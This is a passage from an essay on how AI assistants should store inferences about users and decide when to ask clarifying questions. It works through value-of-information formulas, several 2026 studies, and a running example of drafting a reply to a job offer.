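The improvements were small. They were clearer just after an ambiguous event, where adding the Buffer reduced the error in book ratings from 0.719 to 0.687 and raised the score for written answers from 0.366 to 0.423. But a Buffer without a Rulebook predicted book ratings slightly worse than having neither, with an error of 0.604. Waiting apparently isn't enough unless the system also has some way to decide when to stop.

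Between 64% and 79% of guesses were still in the Buffer when the user's history ended, and the manager promoted only 2% to 6%. It used the others mainly as background, citing the Buffer in 15% to 18% of its changes to the Profile. The histories contained at most 105 interactions, so an assistant in daily use could accumulate a long list of unconfirmed guesses about its user.

Those suspicions are still stored inferences, and they could be almost as damaging in court as confirmed ones. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend the same access, retention and deletion rules for the Buffer as for the Profile. An expiry date would also help, since a guess that has gained no support in six months is probably not worth keeping.

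Conversation is also harder to learn from than star ratings. UAPM can check each prediction against the user's rating, and during training, a teacher model with access to the user's later ratings guided the manager's decisions. If Renata sends a draft that is too soft, the assistant may never get feedback that it was too soft.

### When a question is worth asking

The assistant could ask the user and settle in seconds a question that the Buffer leaves open for months. Whether it should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be right and what happens if it's wrong.

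Suppose the assistant's guess is right with probability p. A right guess gains g, a wrong one costs l, and asking costs c. Acting on the guess is worth, on average,

pg − (1 − p)l

If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worth g − c. Subtracting the first value from the second shows that asking is better when

(1 − p)(g + l) > c

Suppose the assistant guesses that Renata wants to accept the job offer without negotiating, with p = 0.6, g = 1, l = 2 and c = 0.3. The left side is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, well above 0.3, so the assistant should ask. Asking is worth 0.7, compared with −0.2 for acting on the guess.

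Now suppose the assistant is unsure whether to end one email with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". It is again right with probability 0.6, but a right guess gains only 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.1. The left side falls to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the assistant should just pick one.

The assistant only needs to know whether p is at least 1 − c/(g + l), the threshold for acting without asking, which comes from rearranging the formula. For the job offer, the threshold is 90%. The earlier estimate for Renata's salary negotiation, based on one gentle email, was only about 53%, so the assistant should ask even if that estimate is 30 points too low. For the sign-off, the threshold is zero, so no amount of doubt would justify asking.

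*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which a language model generates the possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve its decision. It asks only if the average improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In one task, the assistant could both infer a user's preferences from five flights they had chosen before and ask about those preferences before recommending the next flight. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered this and three other kinds of task with various penalties for asking.

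OpenAI gives its models similar advice in a passage that *SpecEval* (2025) quotes. The company warns that trivial questions can waste the user's time and suggests stating an assumption the user can correct. It treats mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse, as more serious.

### Drafts that users can correct

The formula assumes that a wrong guess does its full damage, but Renata will read the draft before she sends it. Suppose she notices a wrong guess with probability d and fixing it costs r. Asking is then better when

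(1 − p)(dr + (1 − d)(g + l)) > c

If r = 0.5 and she always notices, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the assistant should write the draft and let her correct it. If she notices only half the time, the left side rises to 0.7 and the assistant should ask. She can easily spot the wrong tone in a draft, but she may not notice that it leaves out salary, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that takes corrections into account. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

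In a second test, REVOIR planned meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked, so asking more didn't guarantee a better result.

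### What questions cost

An assistant with a good task memory can often find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search old records or interrupt a person. Let ρ be the probability that the records contain the answer, and a the chance that one search finds it if it's there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

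ρa(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − ρ + ρ(1 − a)ᵏ)

With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.6, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails, a second search has a 17% chance of success, and if that fails too, a third has an 8% chance. So the assistant should usually search briefly before it asks.

The model includes the burden of interrupting someone separately from the burdens of answering and of waiting for the answer. It also covers people who supervise several agents at once and must divide their attention among the agents' questions. In 864 invented cases, coordinating these questions reduced the total burden by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

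Repeated questions from a single assistant have a similar effect. Suppose five details of Renata's reply are uncertain, and settling each has a benefit of 0.5. If every question put a burden of 0.3 on her, the assistant should ask all five. But if she grows impatient, so that the burden rises from 0.3 for the first question to 0.6 for the second and 0.9 for the third, it should ask only the question that matters most and guess the rest.

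Repeating an answer is tiring too. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 people who use language models heavily, and one complained, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted." That small survey is a reason to save answers as explicit settings. Asking Renata about her sign-off isn't worthwhile for one email, because the benefit is 0.12 and the burden of asking is 0.3. If she sends 200 emails a year and the assistant remembers her choice, the benefit of asking once rises to about 24.

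Assistants can also learn to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some details from descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them from a simulated user who might lose patience. They then had 76 people use the model to recreate reference images, in 456 sessions. The trained model produced closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time.

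Even a good question can have an awkward side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations, and half of the people answered two questions before each one. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by scheduling an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

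| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and checked the plan less. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan they had been asked about (60%) than in another part (43%). For example, someone who had said they wanted to install the lock themselves would see that the plan respected this, but might miss the late delivery in the same paragraph.

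The researchers planted the faults, so these rates don't show how often questions lead to bad decisions in ordinary use. But I was too optimistic to assume in my formula that an answer removes the risk. Asking the question makes one mistake less likely and may make the others more harmful.

### One request, three designs

Renata's original three chats can now feed three different memories. A few weeks later she writes, "They've offered me the job. Help me reply."

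| | Task memory | Full person model | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | The application, its dates and the CV decision; one-page CVs and British spelling | The same, plus "within an hour of her mother", "prefers job security to higher pay" and "avoids conflict" | The task records, settings and stated fact about her mother, each linked to her words |
| What happens to the guesses | It makes none to store | They go into the prompt as facts | They stay out of the prompt, in a buffer with an expiry date, or nobody writes them down |
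| What it does with the request | Asks whether she wants to negotiate, what tone she wants and whether anything else matters | Writes a warm acceptance that doesn't mention salary | Asks whether she wants to negotiate, then writes a polite draft |
| What it saves afterwards | "Asked for more pay; awaiting reply" | "Accepted first offer", perhaps as more evidence that she avoids conflict | "Asked for more pay; awaiting reply" |

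The task memory is safe but a little tedious. It has no record of how Renata likes to write to people, and the assistant can't use it to warn her if the offer is for an office two hours from her mother. She would have to remember that herself or explain it again.

With the person model, she gets a finished letter immediately, which is the best of the three results if both guesses are right. But with the values used earlier, acting on the guess loses 0.2 on average.

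In the mixed design, the assistant asks its one question about the salary, where a mistake is expensive and hard to notice. It can infer the tone from her earlier emails, because she can easily change a draft that sounds too soft. It also checks the office's location against what she said about her mother. Since she may read the draft less carefully after answering a question, the assistant should point out the salary figure and the start date rather than rely on her to check them.

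Jarvis, a voice assistant, already divides its memory roughly this way. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who normally spends forty dollars on snacks but wants to spend sixty tonight. Jarvis saves the forty-dollar budget as a lasting fact and the sixty-dollar budget as part of tonight's task. It adds to the user's profile only when a separate model is at least 80% confident that the user is stating a lasting fact about themselves or asking Jarvis to remember one. If Jarvis can't tell which task a remark refers to, it leaves every task unchanged and either answers or asks one specific question.

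Jarvis scored 4.19 out of 5 on 80 questions about earlier spoken conversations, while a rival's default memory scored 1.45. But Jarvis gave its answering model 700 tokens of evidence, compared with the rival's 55. The result shows the value of keeping more detail, but doesn't test the rule about what may enter the profile.

An assistant with a mixed design would also take longer to learn about a user who rarely talks about themselves. At first it would have to ask more questions or give blander answers, while an assistant with a person model could start guessing after a few chats.

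An assistant that infers things about a user only when needed may have no stored guess to delete when the user corrects it. If Renata says, "Don't assume I want to be gentle," the assistant has to save her correction as an explicit setting and check it before making the inference again.
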